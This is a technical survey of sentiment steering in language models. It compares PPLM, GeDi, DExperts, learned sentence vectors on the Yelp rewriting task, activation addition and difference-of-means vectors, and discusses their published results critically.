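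PPLM changes a frozen model's activations, as a steering vector does, but it calculates a new change for every token of every text. The changes that make a continuation of "The soup was" more positive aren't reused for the next text. Only the classifier is, and each new text requires its own backward passes. A steering vector can be stored and reused, and applying it takes one addition per token. But PPLM's changes can adapt to the text so far, while a fixed vector always pushes in the same direction.

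### Rivals that change the output probabilities

Because weighted decoding did poorly, Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations works better than reweighting the output. Two methods soon cast doubt on this conclusion by reweighting the output with a better signal.

GeDi uses a second, smaller language model as its classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on IMDb reviews, with a label in front of each review that marked it as positive or negative. During generation this model runs twice per token, once with each label, and Bayes' rule turns the two results into the probability that the text is positive. If both labels are equally common, this is

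P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / ( P(text | positive) + P(text | negative) )

GeDi can score the whole vocabulary at once because a language model gives a probability to every next token in a single pass. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each candidate. For each token, GeDi takes the probability that the text would have the desired attribute if that token came next, raises it to a power, and multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the result.

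The comparison between labels also cancels out the influence of the training data's subject. The word "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative film reviews, so GeDi barely raises its probability. Krause and colleagues tested this on openings of book chapters. Annotators thought 61% of the outputs resembled film reviews when the fine-tuned model wrote positive text by itself, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL. On a positivity scale from 1 to 5, the guided model scored 3.65 when steered toward positive and 1.98 when steered toward negative, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token.

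DExperts, introduced in the first section, has no classifier. Its formula is

P̃ = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z is the main model's logits, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the positive "expert" and the negative "anti-expert", and α sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues used α = 3.2 for sentiment. If the expert's logit for "tasty" is 1 higher than the anti-expert's, and their logits for "warm" are equal, the odds of "tasty" against "warm" rise by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. They trained each expert on fewer than 5,000 film reviews, which took about three minutes on one graphics card.

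Liu and colleagues collected neutral prompts, which GPT-2 Large continued positively about half the time, and negative prompts, which it never continued positively. They then tested steering toward positive sentiment. The running times come from their toxicity experiment.

| Method | Positive, from neutral prompts | Positive, from negative prompts | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
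| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 | 0.33 |

PPLM hardly changed the sentiment of continuations of neutral prompts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of the prompts and reused settings they had chosen for toxicity. They also scored all 25 continuations of each prompt, while PPLM's best results in 2019 depended on keeping the best of ten samples. A few extremely garbled outputs account for much of its high perplexity. Lorandi and Belz re-tested PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on more equal terms in 2026.

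Even so, GeDi and DExperts had shown that methods acting on the output could control sentiment well with a small fraction of the computation. Weighted decoding was probably weak because its classifier had only one layer, not because it acted on the output.

None of this solved the Yelp rewriting task. Liu and colleagues tried DExperts on it by replacing the main model with BART, a model that can reproduce its input. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which is positive but no longer mentions the food or the staff. They concluded that rewriting needed further innovation.

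### Classifier guidance in 2026

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts are older methods, and their results describe GPT-2-era models. The classifier's gradient is still used, but in a different kind of system. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAR-LDM, a model that generates a plan for its text before writing it. The plan is a vector of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the coming text. The model produces this vector by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise over about 50 steps, and then writes its continuation from the finished plan.

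To control sentiment, a small classifier scores the unfinished plan z at each step, and its gradient changes the direction of the next one:

direction = ∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(a|z)

This is the gradient of the logarithm of PPLM's starting formula, with a strength setting s. The gradient passes only through the small classifier and acts on one plan for the whole continuation, whereas PPLM had to send it back through the language model for every token. Control therefore adds negligible computation, although the planning itself takes time. With 15 to 20 planning steps, which gave most of the gain in quality, STAR-LDM took about as long as GPT-2 XL.

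Lovelace and colleagues generated ten continuations for each of 1,000 neutral prompts. At s = 2, the positive sentiment score was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of fluency. Steering toward negative sentiment brought the score close to zero, while perplexity stayed below that of unmodified GPT-2 Large. DExperts lost more fluency for the same degree of negative sentiment. These scores call for some caution because they came from an automatic classifier, and human and classifier ratings differed in the PPLM experiment. Unlike PPLM, STAR-LDM doesn't keep the language model frozen. Lovelace and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large and trained all 956 million weights of the combined system on about 16 billion tokens, so only the classifier is plug-and-play.

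Work on output probabilities has meanwhile become simpler. The token-counting method of An and colleagues, described in the first section, scores each token from its counts alone:

score = (log-odds in target texts − log-odds in other texts) / standard error

The division lowers the scores of rare tokens, whose counts are unreliable. Li and colleagues used a similar method in 2018 to find and delete sentiment phrases on Yelp, whereas An and colleagues use the counts to favour words during generation. The best results on reading level came from adding 1.5 to the logits of the favoured tokens, which multiplies their odds against other tokens by about 4.5.

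On the reading-level test where this method reached 85%, GeDi reached 39% and DExperts 35%, about what guessing among three levels would give. On politeness, token counting reached 77% and DExperts 69%. The two were nearly level on toxicity, where token counting had slightly higher accuracy and DExperts had a higher F1 score. The large gap on reading level may be partly because the older methods transferred badly to a task with three classes. An and colleagues didn't test sentiment, and neither they nor Lovelace and colleagues steered a chat model that already follows a request for a positive review.

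## Vectors learned for single sentences, and the Yelp experiment of 2022

A learned steering vector is trained with gradient descent before the model starts writing, whereas PPLM runs gradient descent at every token. Researchers trained each of the first such vectors to make a frozen model write one particular sentence, whatever its sentiment. They later tried to turn complaints into praise by doing arithmetic on the vectors.

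### Making a frozen model write a given sentence

In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a frozen language model could serve as a general-purpose decoder. In translation, for example, a small encoder would turn a foreign sentence into a vector, and an ordinary English model would turn the vector into English. This can work only if every English sentence has a vector that makes the model write it. The researchers searched for these vectors directly, without an encoder.

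Their models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that keep two running vectors in each layer, a hidden state and a cell state. They trained the models on up to 50 million sentences of news and then froze them. The largest had two layers of 1,024 units, so its full state was 2 × 2 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers. To steer it, they added the same vector z to the state before every word:

h_t = f(h_t₋₁ + z, x_t)

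Here f is the frozen network, h is its state and x_t is the latest word. Adding z at every step keeps the information in z from fading as the sentence gets longer.

The largest model reproduced 100 unseen news sentences almost perfectly when z had 4,096 numbers, with a BLEU score of 99.8. When the researchers used a shorter z and expanded it with a fixed random matrix, the score fell to 77.0 at 2,048 numbers and 54.8 at 512. Smaller models did worse, especially on long sentences. After a model produced one wrong word, it rarely produced a correct one.

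The vectors were hard to find. Adam, the most common variant of gradient descent, never got above 1 BLEU, so the team had to use conjugate gradient, an older method, with up to 10,000 iterations per sentence. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on this line of work, Subramani (2026) recalls that the procedure was very slow and hard to run on graphics cards, which limited its adoption.

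The difficulty largely disappeared with transformers. Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and found that Adam was enough. Each vector had 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2's activations, and the vectors reached an average BLEU of 98.4 on sentences of up to 100 words. They added each vector to the embeddings (the vectors from the lookup table), in every layer, and before the prediction head.

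### The procedure of 2022

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues showed that one layer was enough. For a target sentence x = x₁, …, x_T, they look for the vector

ẑ = argmax over z of Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁, z)

This is the vector under which GPT-2 gives the whole sentence the highest probability. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random z of 768 numbers.
2. Run GPT-2 on the target sentence, adding z to the activations at the chosen layer. The model reads the correct earlier words at each position and gives a probability to every possible next token.
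3. Calculate the loss L, which is the negative log probability of the correct tokens.
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to z. GPT-2's 117 million weights stay fixed.
5. Change z a little so that L falls, and return to step 2, for at most 500 rounds.

To test the learned vector z, the researchers give GPT-2 only a start-of-sentence marker, add z and let the model write by greedy decoding. Every correct token then has to be the most likely one at its position, because a single mistake changes the input for all later tokens.

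The published pseudocode has a sign error in step 5. It prints the update as z = z + η · ∂L/∂z, where η is the learning rate, but the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so descent has to subtract it:

z ← z − η · ∂L/∂z

Suppose z is a single number and the loss is (z − 3)², which is lowest at z = 3. At z = 1 the gradient is −4. With η = 0.1, subtracting η times the gradient moves z to 1.4, closer to 3, while adding it moves z to 0.6, farther away. The sign error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, because the experiments used Adam, which minimises a loss by default, and vectors that maximised the loss would not have reproduced the sentences.

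### Where the vector has to go

The test sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, with equal numbers from each of eight length ranges. The first section gave the scores for the middle layers and the prediction head, and the full results in the table show more precisely where recovery fails. Vectors were added at every step unless otherwise noted. GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

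| Where the vector is added | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 34.0 |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.3 |
| Layer 0, after the feed-forward part | 97.7 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention, first step only | 99.8 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.0 |
| Layer 11, after the feed-forward part | 6.3 |
| Just before the prediction head | 6.7 |

The last three rows are the most informative. A vector added after the attention part of the final layer passes through only one feed-forward network and the prediction head, yet it scores 86, compared with 6 for a vector added after that network. The feed-forward network can combine the vector with what the model has read so far, so the same z favours different words at different positions, whereas the prediction head can only give each word a fixed bonus.

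Adding the vector only at the first step works for a different reason. It changes the first token's activation, and attention in the layers above can carry information from that position to every later token, so the sentence stays available to the model throughout.

The low score at the embeddings is harder to explain. Subramani and colleagues suggest that this layer holds only low-level information about words, but part of the problem may be the search for vectors. In the 2020 experiments, vectors added at the embeddings had an average BLEU of 44.6, but the best of four random starts for each sentence averaged 71.9, so many sentences had good vectors that the search often missed.

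The researchers also tried a soft prompt, placing their trained vectors in front of the input instead of adding them to a layer. One prompt vector scored 81.7 on the sentences from books, and ten scored 98.7. Fifty did no better than ten, although they contain 38,400 numbers, compared with 768 for the single vector in the middle layers.

Later work on larger models shows that the input vectors in the 2022 prompt version were weak mostly because of GPT-2's limitations. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained one input vector per text. GPT-2 recovered only 11 of 20 short passages of about 23 tokens and none of the long ones, but Llama 3.1 8B recovered every passage, including texts of more than 200 tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, got the same Llama model to predict up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one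 input vector, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

### Memorised text or knowledge of English?

A vector of 768 numbers takes 1,536 bytes when stored at 16 bits per number, while a text of 128 words takes about 900. In principle, then, the vector z could contain the whole sentence, and GPT-2 would only be decoding it.

Shortening the vector gives a rough idea of how many numbers it needs. When Subramani and colleagues did this, BLEU fell from 100 with all 768 numbers to 93.9 with 576, 83.3 with 384 and 43.4 with 192. The shorter vectors could still recover short sentences and failed mainly on long ones, as expected if each extra word uses some of the vector's capacity.

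They then tested for memorisation with two control sets: the sentences from books with their tokens in random order, and "gibberish" made of tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. A vector that merely stored tokens would recover both sets as well as the real sentences. Recovery was best for the real sentences, lower for the shuffled ones and lowest for gibberish, and the gap was especially large when they added the vector only at the first step. Similarly, in the LSTM experiments, recovery of random sequences had dropped quickly beyond about 25 tokens.

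The researchers concluded that the vectors don't simply memorise and that they make use of the language model. This is correct but incomplete, since the vectors could also recover a good deal of gibberish, which means they can store arbitrary tokens too. Kuratov and colleagues' measurements explain both findings. On Llama 3.1 8B, one vector held up to 1,568 tokens of natural text but only 792 tokens of random words. They also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, and the results were similar, at about 4,900 bits for natural text and 4,500 for random words. The vector supplies a roughly fixed amount of information, but it can hold more natural text because the model can predict much of that text without it.

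Exact recovery is also weak evidence that a vector represents a sentence in a form that can be edited. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) examined input vectors like Kuratov and colleagues'. They found that the usual accuracy figure can mislead because the model is given the correct earlier tokens during the test. Vectors that scored 99% on this test reproduced less than 1% of the text when Llama models had to write it unaided, because the remaining errors were almost all in the first two tokens. By adding the target tokens one at a time and requiring perfect recovery at each stage, they still got exact copies averaging 1,438 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B.

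Even these perfect vectors were of little use for anything else. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one in front of a multiple-choice question, the model's accuracy dropped, even though the model was also given the original text. When the model had to write its answer, it failed almost completely. They describe the mechanism as "brittle steering" that overrides the model's normal computation.

The 2022 scores came from greedy decoding, so the first of these problems doesn't affect them. The second might, although nobody has shown that it carries over from input vectors in Llama to middle-layer vectors in GPT-2. Sentiment transfer is a good test for the second problem, because the edited vector has to produce a sentence it wasn't trained to produce.

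### Signs of order among the vectors

Before the Yelp experiment, Subramani and colleagues had some evidence that their vectors were arranged sensibly. They trained eight vectors from different random starts for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average still reproduced it, with a BLEU of 99.4.

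Distances between vectors also reflected meaning to some extent. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the similarity between the two sentences' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's own final activations and 0.43 for averages of GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector. Systems trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another reached up to 0.77.

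Mixing two vectors also often produced readable text. One example mixed the vectors for two Yelp sentences, "all was hot and good" and a complaint that a turkey sandwich "was kinda blah". With 70% of the second vector in the mixture, GPT-2 wrote about the turkey sandwich but called it "pretty darn good", keeping the sentiment of the first sentence.

Much of the space between and around the sentence vectors does not correspond to complete sentences. When the researchers drew 24 random vectors with the same average and spread as their Yelp vectors, only five produced complete sentences. The rest produced fragments such as "kitchen" or "hotel". An edit that moves a vector too far or in the wrong direction can therefore prevent GPT-2 from producing a sensible sentence.

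### Arithmetic on sentence vectors before GPT-2

The arithmetic came from work on autoencoders. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019), by Shen, Mueller and colleagues, trained autoencoders on Yelp sentences without the sentiment labels. The researchers then encoded 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged the vectors of each group, and added the difference between the averages to the vector of a new sentence. Their denoising autoencoder learned to rebuild sentences from copies with randomly deleted words, which placed similar sentences near each other and made the arithmetic work better.

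Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, came closest to a learned steering vector for sentiment. They, too, trained an autoencoder on unlabelled Yelp sentences, but then froze it and trained a small network to calculate the offset:

Φ(z) = z + V · σ(W · z)

Here z is the vector of the source sentence, V and W are trained matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. A fixed average shifts every sentence by the same amount, but this network computes the shift from z, so it can shift a complaint about slow service differently from one about cold soup.

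There are no paired sentences to learn from, so the training loss combines three goals:

loss = s · (sentiment loss) + (1 − s) · (content loss) + c · (adversarial loss)

The sentiment loss comes from a classifier that takes the new vector as input. The content loss grows with the angle between the new vector and the old one. For the adversarial loss, a discriminator is trained to distinguish shifted vectors from the encoder's own, and the network is trained to produce shifted vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish. This keeps the shifted vectors in the part of the space that the decoder can turn into sentences. The 24 random vectors illustrate the problem of leaving that part of the space for GPT-2.

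Mai and colleagues tested four methods on the same frozen autoencoder, changing sentiment only from negative to positive. The table gives each method's scores at its most accurate setting. The last column shows how much computation each method adds to encoding and decoding, relative to what the learned offset adds.

| Method | Control accuracy | Self-BLEU | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset between averages | 96.8% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
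| Gradient steps for each sentence | 94.9% | 10.8 | 70 |
| Learned offset | 87.1% | 22.1 | 1 |
| Learned offset, then gradient steps | 93.1% | 18.1 | 2,820 |

These rows alone don't show which method is best because the accuracies differ, but the learned offset also kept more of the sentence than the fixed one at similar accuracy. At the highest strength, the fixed offset turned "i will never be back" into "i love this place!", while the learned offset gave "i will be back!" The first output has the right sentiment but could be a rewrite of almost any complaint.

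The learned offset still worked mostly by swapping words. It changed a sentence about an empty checkout to "the cash area was great and was wonderful with watching the front desk". In "definitely disappointed that i could not use my birthday gift", it removed "not" but kept "disappointed", so the sentence no longer made sense. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which had learned to place sentences close together when they shared words, even if their meanings differed.

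### The Yelp experiment

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues applied the older, fixed offset to GPT-2, a language model that had never been trained as an autoencoder. GPT-2 has no encoder that turns a sentence into a vector, so they used their optimisation procedure instead.

They used Shen and colleagues' Yelp sentence set, although the paper's introduction cites the set of whole reviews from 2015. From the validation data they took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and trained a vector for each. To make a negative test sentence positive, they trained a vector for that sentence as well and calculated

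z_new = z_source + λ · (mean of the positive vectors − mean of the negative vectors)

The researchers added z_new to GPT-2's activations after the attention part of layer 7, at the first step only, then let the model generate the text. To steer in the opposite direction, they swapped the two means. They tried ten steering strengths from 0.25 to 10.

To illustrate what the averaging is meant to do, suppose each vector has two numbers. The first mostly reflects sentiment, and the second mostly reflects the topic, with positive values for food and negative values for staff.

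| Sentence | Learned vector |
|---|---|
| The soup was great | (1, 2) |
| The waiter was kind | (2, −2) |
| *Mean of the positive sentences* | (1.5, 0) |
| The soup was cold | (−2, 2) |
| The waiter was rude | (−1, −2) |
| *Mean of the negative sentences* | (−1.5, 0) |

The topics cancel out in each mean, so the offset is (1.5, 0) − (−1.5, 0) = (3, 0), which changes only the sentiment. If "the desserts were very bland" has the vector (−2, 1), adding the offset gives (1, 1) at λ = 1 and (2.5, 1) at λ = 1.5. The sentence becomes more positive and is still about food.

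The cancelling depends on balanced samples. If both negative sentences had been about soup, with vectors (−2, 2) and (−1, 2), their mean would be (−1.5, 2) and the offset would be (3, −2). At λ = 1 the dessert sentence would then move to (1, −1), toward praise for the staff. Using a hundred sentences per class makes such an imbalance less likely, and the researchers report that even ten per class gave competitive results. However, GPT-2's real vectors have no coordinate reserved for sentiment, and the training objective does not include it. The method relies on sentiment being the main difference between the two averages.

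### What GPT-2 wrote as the strength rose

The main examples in the paper are one negative and one positive sentence:

| λ | Toward positive | Toward negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | the desserts were very bland. | the taste is excellent! |
| 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | the desserts were very tasty. | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter |
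| 2.0 | the desserts were very tasty. | the taste is unpleasant. |

Each sentence's learned vector lies in a region of vectors that all make GPT-2 write exactly that sentence, so adding a small offset doesn't change the output. Once the vector leaves that region, the output can change abruptly, as in the first section's toy model.

The second column also shows that a higher strength doesn't always make the text less fluent. At 1.5, the vector seems to fall between two sentences, and GPT-2 repeats itself. At 2.0, GPT-2 produces another well-formed sentence. Fluency still generally declines as strength increases, and the researchers found that high strengths often led to repeated words and phrases.

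The appendix gives eight more examples, with more mixed results. "My goodness it was so gross" became "my goodness it was so good" at λ = 2.0, a nearly perfect rewrite. "It was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night", which is negative but no longer about food. "It is always good to find quality local spots when traveling" became "it was always going to be a long time", which loses the original content and has no clear sentiment. GPT-2 dropped only "zero" and "review" from "if i could give them a zero star review i would!", and the result is hardly positive.

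The strength needed also varies by sentence, so no single λ suits them all. "Fries are n't worth coming back" had already become "fries are good" at 0.5, while "i highly recommend this place!" stayed the same until 2.0, when it became "i was very disappointed". The researchers judged the outputs more fluent and accurate when steering from negative to positive than the reverse, an asymmetry these examples also suggest.

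### How good "comparable" is

The abstract describes the method's performance on Yelp as "comparable to models tailored to this task". The evidence is a curve showing self-BLEU and control accuracy, the latter measured by a RoBERTa classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on Yelp. The curve shows the usual trade-off, in which a larger λ raises accuracy but preserves less of the original wording. The paper gives no table of the values, no fluency score and no human rating.

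By "models tailored to this task", the researchers mean autoencoders. The curve runs close to Shen and colleagues' cross-aligned autoencoder of 2017 and to the autoencoders from *Educating Text Autoencoders*, whose published scores give an idea of the level:

| System | Offset strength | Control accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder (2017) | – | 81.7% | 12.4 | 38.4 |
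| Adversarial autoencoder | 1 | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

The adversarial autoencoder in the second row mostly copies its input, and the denoising one in the last row gets the sentiment right but shares few phrases with the source. People also change many words when they rewrite a sentence, so a low self-BLEU doesn't prove that a rewrite is bad, but these systems had known problems with content. In the 2018 human evaluation, the cross-aligned autoencoder did worse than a program that only retrieved existing reviews, so matching it was a modest achievement by the standards of 2022.

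The paper also compares the method with AutoBot, from *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (2021), by Montero, Pappas and Smith. AutoBot does the same arithmetic with vectors from an autoencoder built on a pretrained transformer. Without any training on Yelp, it performed about as well as a denoising autoencoder trained on Yelp, and when it was also trained on Yelp, it did better at accuracies above 40%. The researchers write that GPT-2 with steering vectors "compares well" with AutoBot.

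Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other systems do much better, mainly those that borrow from unsupervised translation, which learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They add that the scores aren't directly comparable, because those systems learn from the full training set and use a different test set. These differences make the size of the gap uncertain, but they give no reason to doubt that it exists.

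The steering method has the advantage of needing very few labels. It used 200 labelled sentences, while the cross-aligned autoencoder learned from more than 440,000. The researchers call the steering method "unsupervised" because it needs no sentence pairs and trains nothing on the labels, though the labels still decide which vectors go into which average. It was also remarkable in 2022 that the arithmetic worked in a general language model that had not been trained to make its vectors easy to edit.

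The main practical drawback is the computation needed to find a vector for each new sentence. An autoencoder produces the vector in one pass through its encoder, while the steering method needs up to 500 forward and backward passes through GPT-2 before it can apply the offset. PPLM, already slow, would need about 90 at most for a sentence of nine tokens. Once the vector exists, trying another λ for the same sentence takes only one more generation.

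Learning a vector for each text is still slow with larger models. Using Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 graphics card, Sastre and Rosá measured about 147 iterations for a text of 100 characters, which took 18 seconds at roughly 8 iterations per second. A smaller Llama model, with about 1 billion weights, ran each iteration faster but needed so many more that it took 70 seconds. Processing the 126,670 test sentences of the Yelp sentence set one at a time, at 18 seconds each, would take 26 days.

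The researchers also tried 19 other rewriting tasks from the StylePTB collection, such as changing active sentences to passive or emphasising an adjective. They scored the outputs with BLEU-1, which counts only the single words an output shares with the correct answer provided for each sentence. On adjective emphasis, the steering vectors scored 0.77 and a fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 0.26. But the researchers used a steering strength of λ = 0.25, and on Yelp twice that strength left most of the printed examples unchanged. For tasks that alter only a few words, a copy of the input would share most of its words with the correct answer. The comparison did not include a system that copies its input, so the high scores are weak evidence that the vectors carried out the edits.

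### The retrospective of 2026

In a 2026 retrospective, Subramani describes the Yelp result more confidently, writing that a single direction "can flip sentiment reliably". The retrospective reports no new sentiment experiment and doesn't reproduce the curve. It reprints the dessert and taste examples, but the taste example stops at λ = 1.5, where the output repeats "bitter". It omits the row in which GPT-2 wrote the fluent "the taste is unpleasant".

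Whether "reliably" is fair depends on how much of the original sentence must be preserved when its sentiment is changed. At λ = 2.0, eight of the ten sentences printed in the 2022 paper clearly have the requested sentiment, so a classifier would probably give the method a good score. But some of those eight are no longer about the original subject, which is a failure in sentiment transfer. The evidence better fits the 2022 paper's description of the method as "comparable" to autoencoders, with fluency problems at high steering strengths.

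The retrospective also calls the method DiffMean, a name that now usually refers to a difference between averages of recorded activations. The Yelp experiment instead averaged vectors that gradient descent had found separately for each sentence. In 2026 Subramani gives the steering vector as λ · (z_pos − z_neg), without a source sentence, which is the form one would use to push new text toward a positive tone. In 2022 this offset was always added to a vector that already made GPT-2 write the customer's sentence. The experiment tested whether the offset could edit that sentence, but did not test whether it could steer GPT-2 by itself.

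## Averaging recorded activations instead of learning vectors

Learning a separate vector for each sentence is slow. In 2023 and 2024, researchers turned to a much faster way to get steering vectors. They recorded a model's activations on text with the wanted attribute and on text without it, then subtracted the second set from the first. This takes one forward pass per text and no gradient descent.

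### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needed only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, activation addition, has four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the frozen model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position: v = h("Love") − h("Hate").
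4. Multiply v by the steering strength λ and add it at the same layer, starting at the first token of the user's prompt. The model then continues as usual.

In the paper's main example, the unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love-minus-hate vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The subtraction seems to matter. When the researchers paired "Love" with a blank prompt instead of "Hate", GPT-2 XL went on writing insults. This is only one printed example, but a plausible explanation is that the activations for "Love" also reflect other features of the prompt, such as its being a single capitalised word. "Hate" shares most of those features, so subtracting its activations removes them.

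Adding recorded activations has a different effect from adding a word to the prompt. When the researchers took the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" straight from GPT-2 XL's lookup table and added their difference at layer 20, the output was hardly angrier. Adding the difference between the activations at layer 20 did produce angry text, so the earlier layers' processing must contribute most of the effect. The researchers also compared a wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of a sentence. Both made GPT-2 XL better at predicting sentences about weddings, but the word raised its perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged.

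For the sentiment test, the model had to continue IMDb film reviews in the opposite sentiment. A classifier evaluated the continuations of 1,000 reviews. FUDGE and PREADD, in the table below, change the output probabilities.

| Method | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompt | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
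| OPT, activation addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, activation addition | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues claim the best result so far for turning negative reviews positive, but this claim rests on the last row, where their method had the advantage of a newer model. On OPT, PREADD changed the sentiment more often than their method did, though its text had about three times the perplexity. Llama 3 was also much harder to steer toward negative sentiment, which they suspect comes from its safety training. The prompt made OPT less likely to turn a negative review positive, but OPT has no instruction tuning, so we can't conclude much from this about prompting a chat model.

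### From one pair to a whole dataset

A vector from one pair of prompts depends heavily on the choice of words, and Turner and colleagues had to search for pairs that worked. Averaging over many texts reduces that dependence. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the usual formula for DiffMean:

v = (1/|D₊|) · Σ a(p) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) · Σ a(p) over D₋

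Here D₊ is the set of texts with the attribute, D₋ is the set without it, and a(p) is the recorded activation for text p. If the attribute has no natural opposite, a common substitute for the second mean is the average activation over the whole dataset.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) explains why a difference of means can work better than more elaborate statistics. If changing a text from negative to positive always shifts its activation by the same vector v*, and each negative text has a positive counterpart, then the difference of means equals v*. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, may return a different direction.

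The four made-up sentences from the previous section show the problem if we treat their vectors as recorded activations. "The soup was great" minus "The soup was cold" is (1, 2) − (−2, 2) = (3, 0). The two waiter sentences differ by the same amount, so the difference of means is also (3, 0), which is pure sentiment. But PCA on the four vectors picks the direction in which they vary most, (1, −2), which is mostly topic. PCA on the two differences doesn't help either, because they are identical and so have no variation.

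Real activations don't shift by exactly the same amount each time, and real datasets are rarely so well matched. Even so, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still uses a difference of means for its steering vectors because that method is simpler and well supported.

### Learned and averaged vectors from the same reviews

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, built learned and averaged vectors from the same Yelp sentence set and compared them. Their two formulas have the same form. For a style s, such as positive sentiment,

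learned: v_s = mean of z over s − mean of z over all other styles

averaged: v_s = mean of a over s − mean of a over all other styles

Here z is a vector trained to make the model write one particular sentence, as in the 2022 experiment, and a is the activation recorded while the model reads a sentence. To steer, the researchers add λ · v_s to the model's activations as it answers a prompt. They use no source-sentence vector, so they tested whether the offset can steer a model by itself, which the 2022 experiment had left open. Comparing each style with all the others also requires fewer vectors. Six emotions need six vectors, instead of the 30 needed for a separate vector for every change from one emotion to another.

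The model was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, with activations of 4,096 numbers. A pilot study had suggested that layers 18, 19 and 20 worked best, so the researchers trained vectors only for those.

| | Learned vectors | Averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences used | Up to 50 characters | Any length |
| Work per sentence | Up to 400 rounds of gradient descent | One forward pass |
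| Usable Yelp vectors per layer | 470 | About 542,000 |
| Time on one A100 graphics card | About 150 hours | At most 8 hours |

Learning produced 470 usable vectors at each of three layers, or 1,410 in total, and each took more than six minutes on average. Recording activations ran at about 19 sentences per second.

The learned vectors may also have been of mixed quality. Konen and colleagues kept those with a loss below 5, because higher losses tended to go with ungrammatical sentences. They don't state whether this loss is summed over the sentence or averaged per token. If it is averaged, a loss of 5 means the model gave the correct tokens a typical probability of under 1%, and many of the vectors would not have reproduced their sentences.

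Before steering with either kind of vector, the researchers used probing to check how much information about sentiment the vectors contained. They trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's label from its vector. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Yelp, the recorded activations reached at least 0.97 from layer 3 onward and were almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. The learned vectors did clearly worse. On a dataset of Shakespearean and modern English, the best scores were 0.96 for activations and 0.80 for learned vectors.

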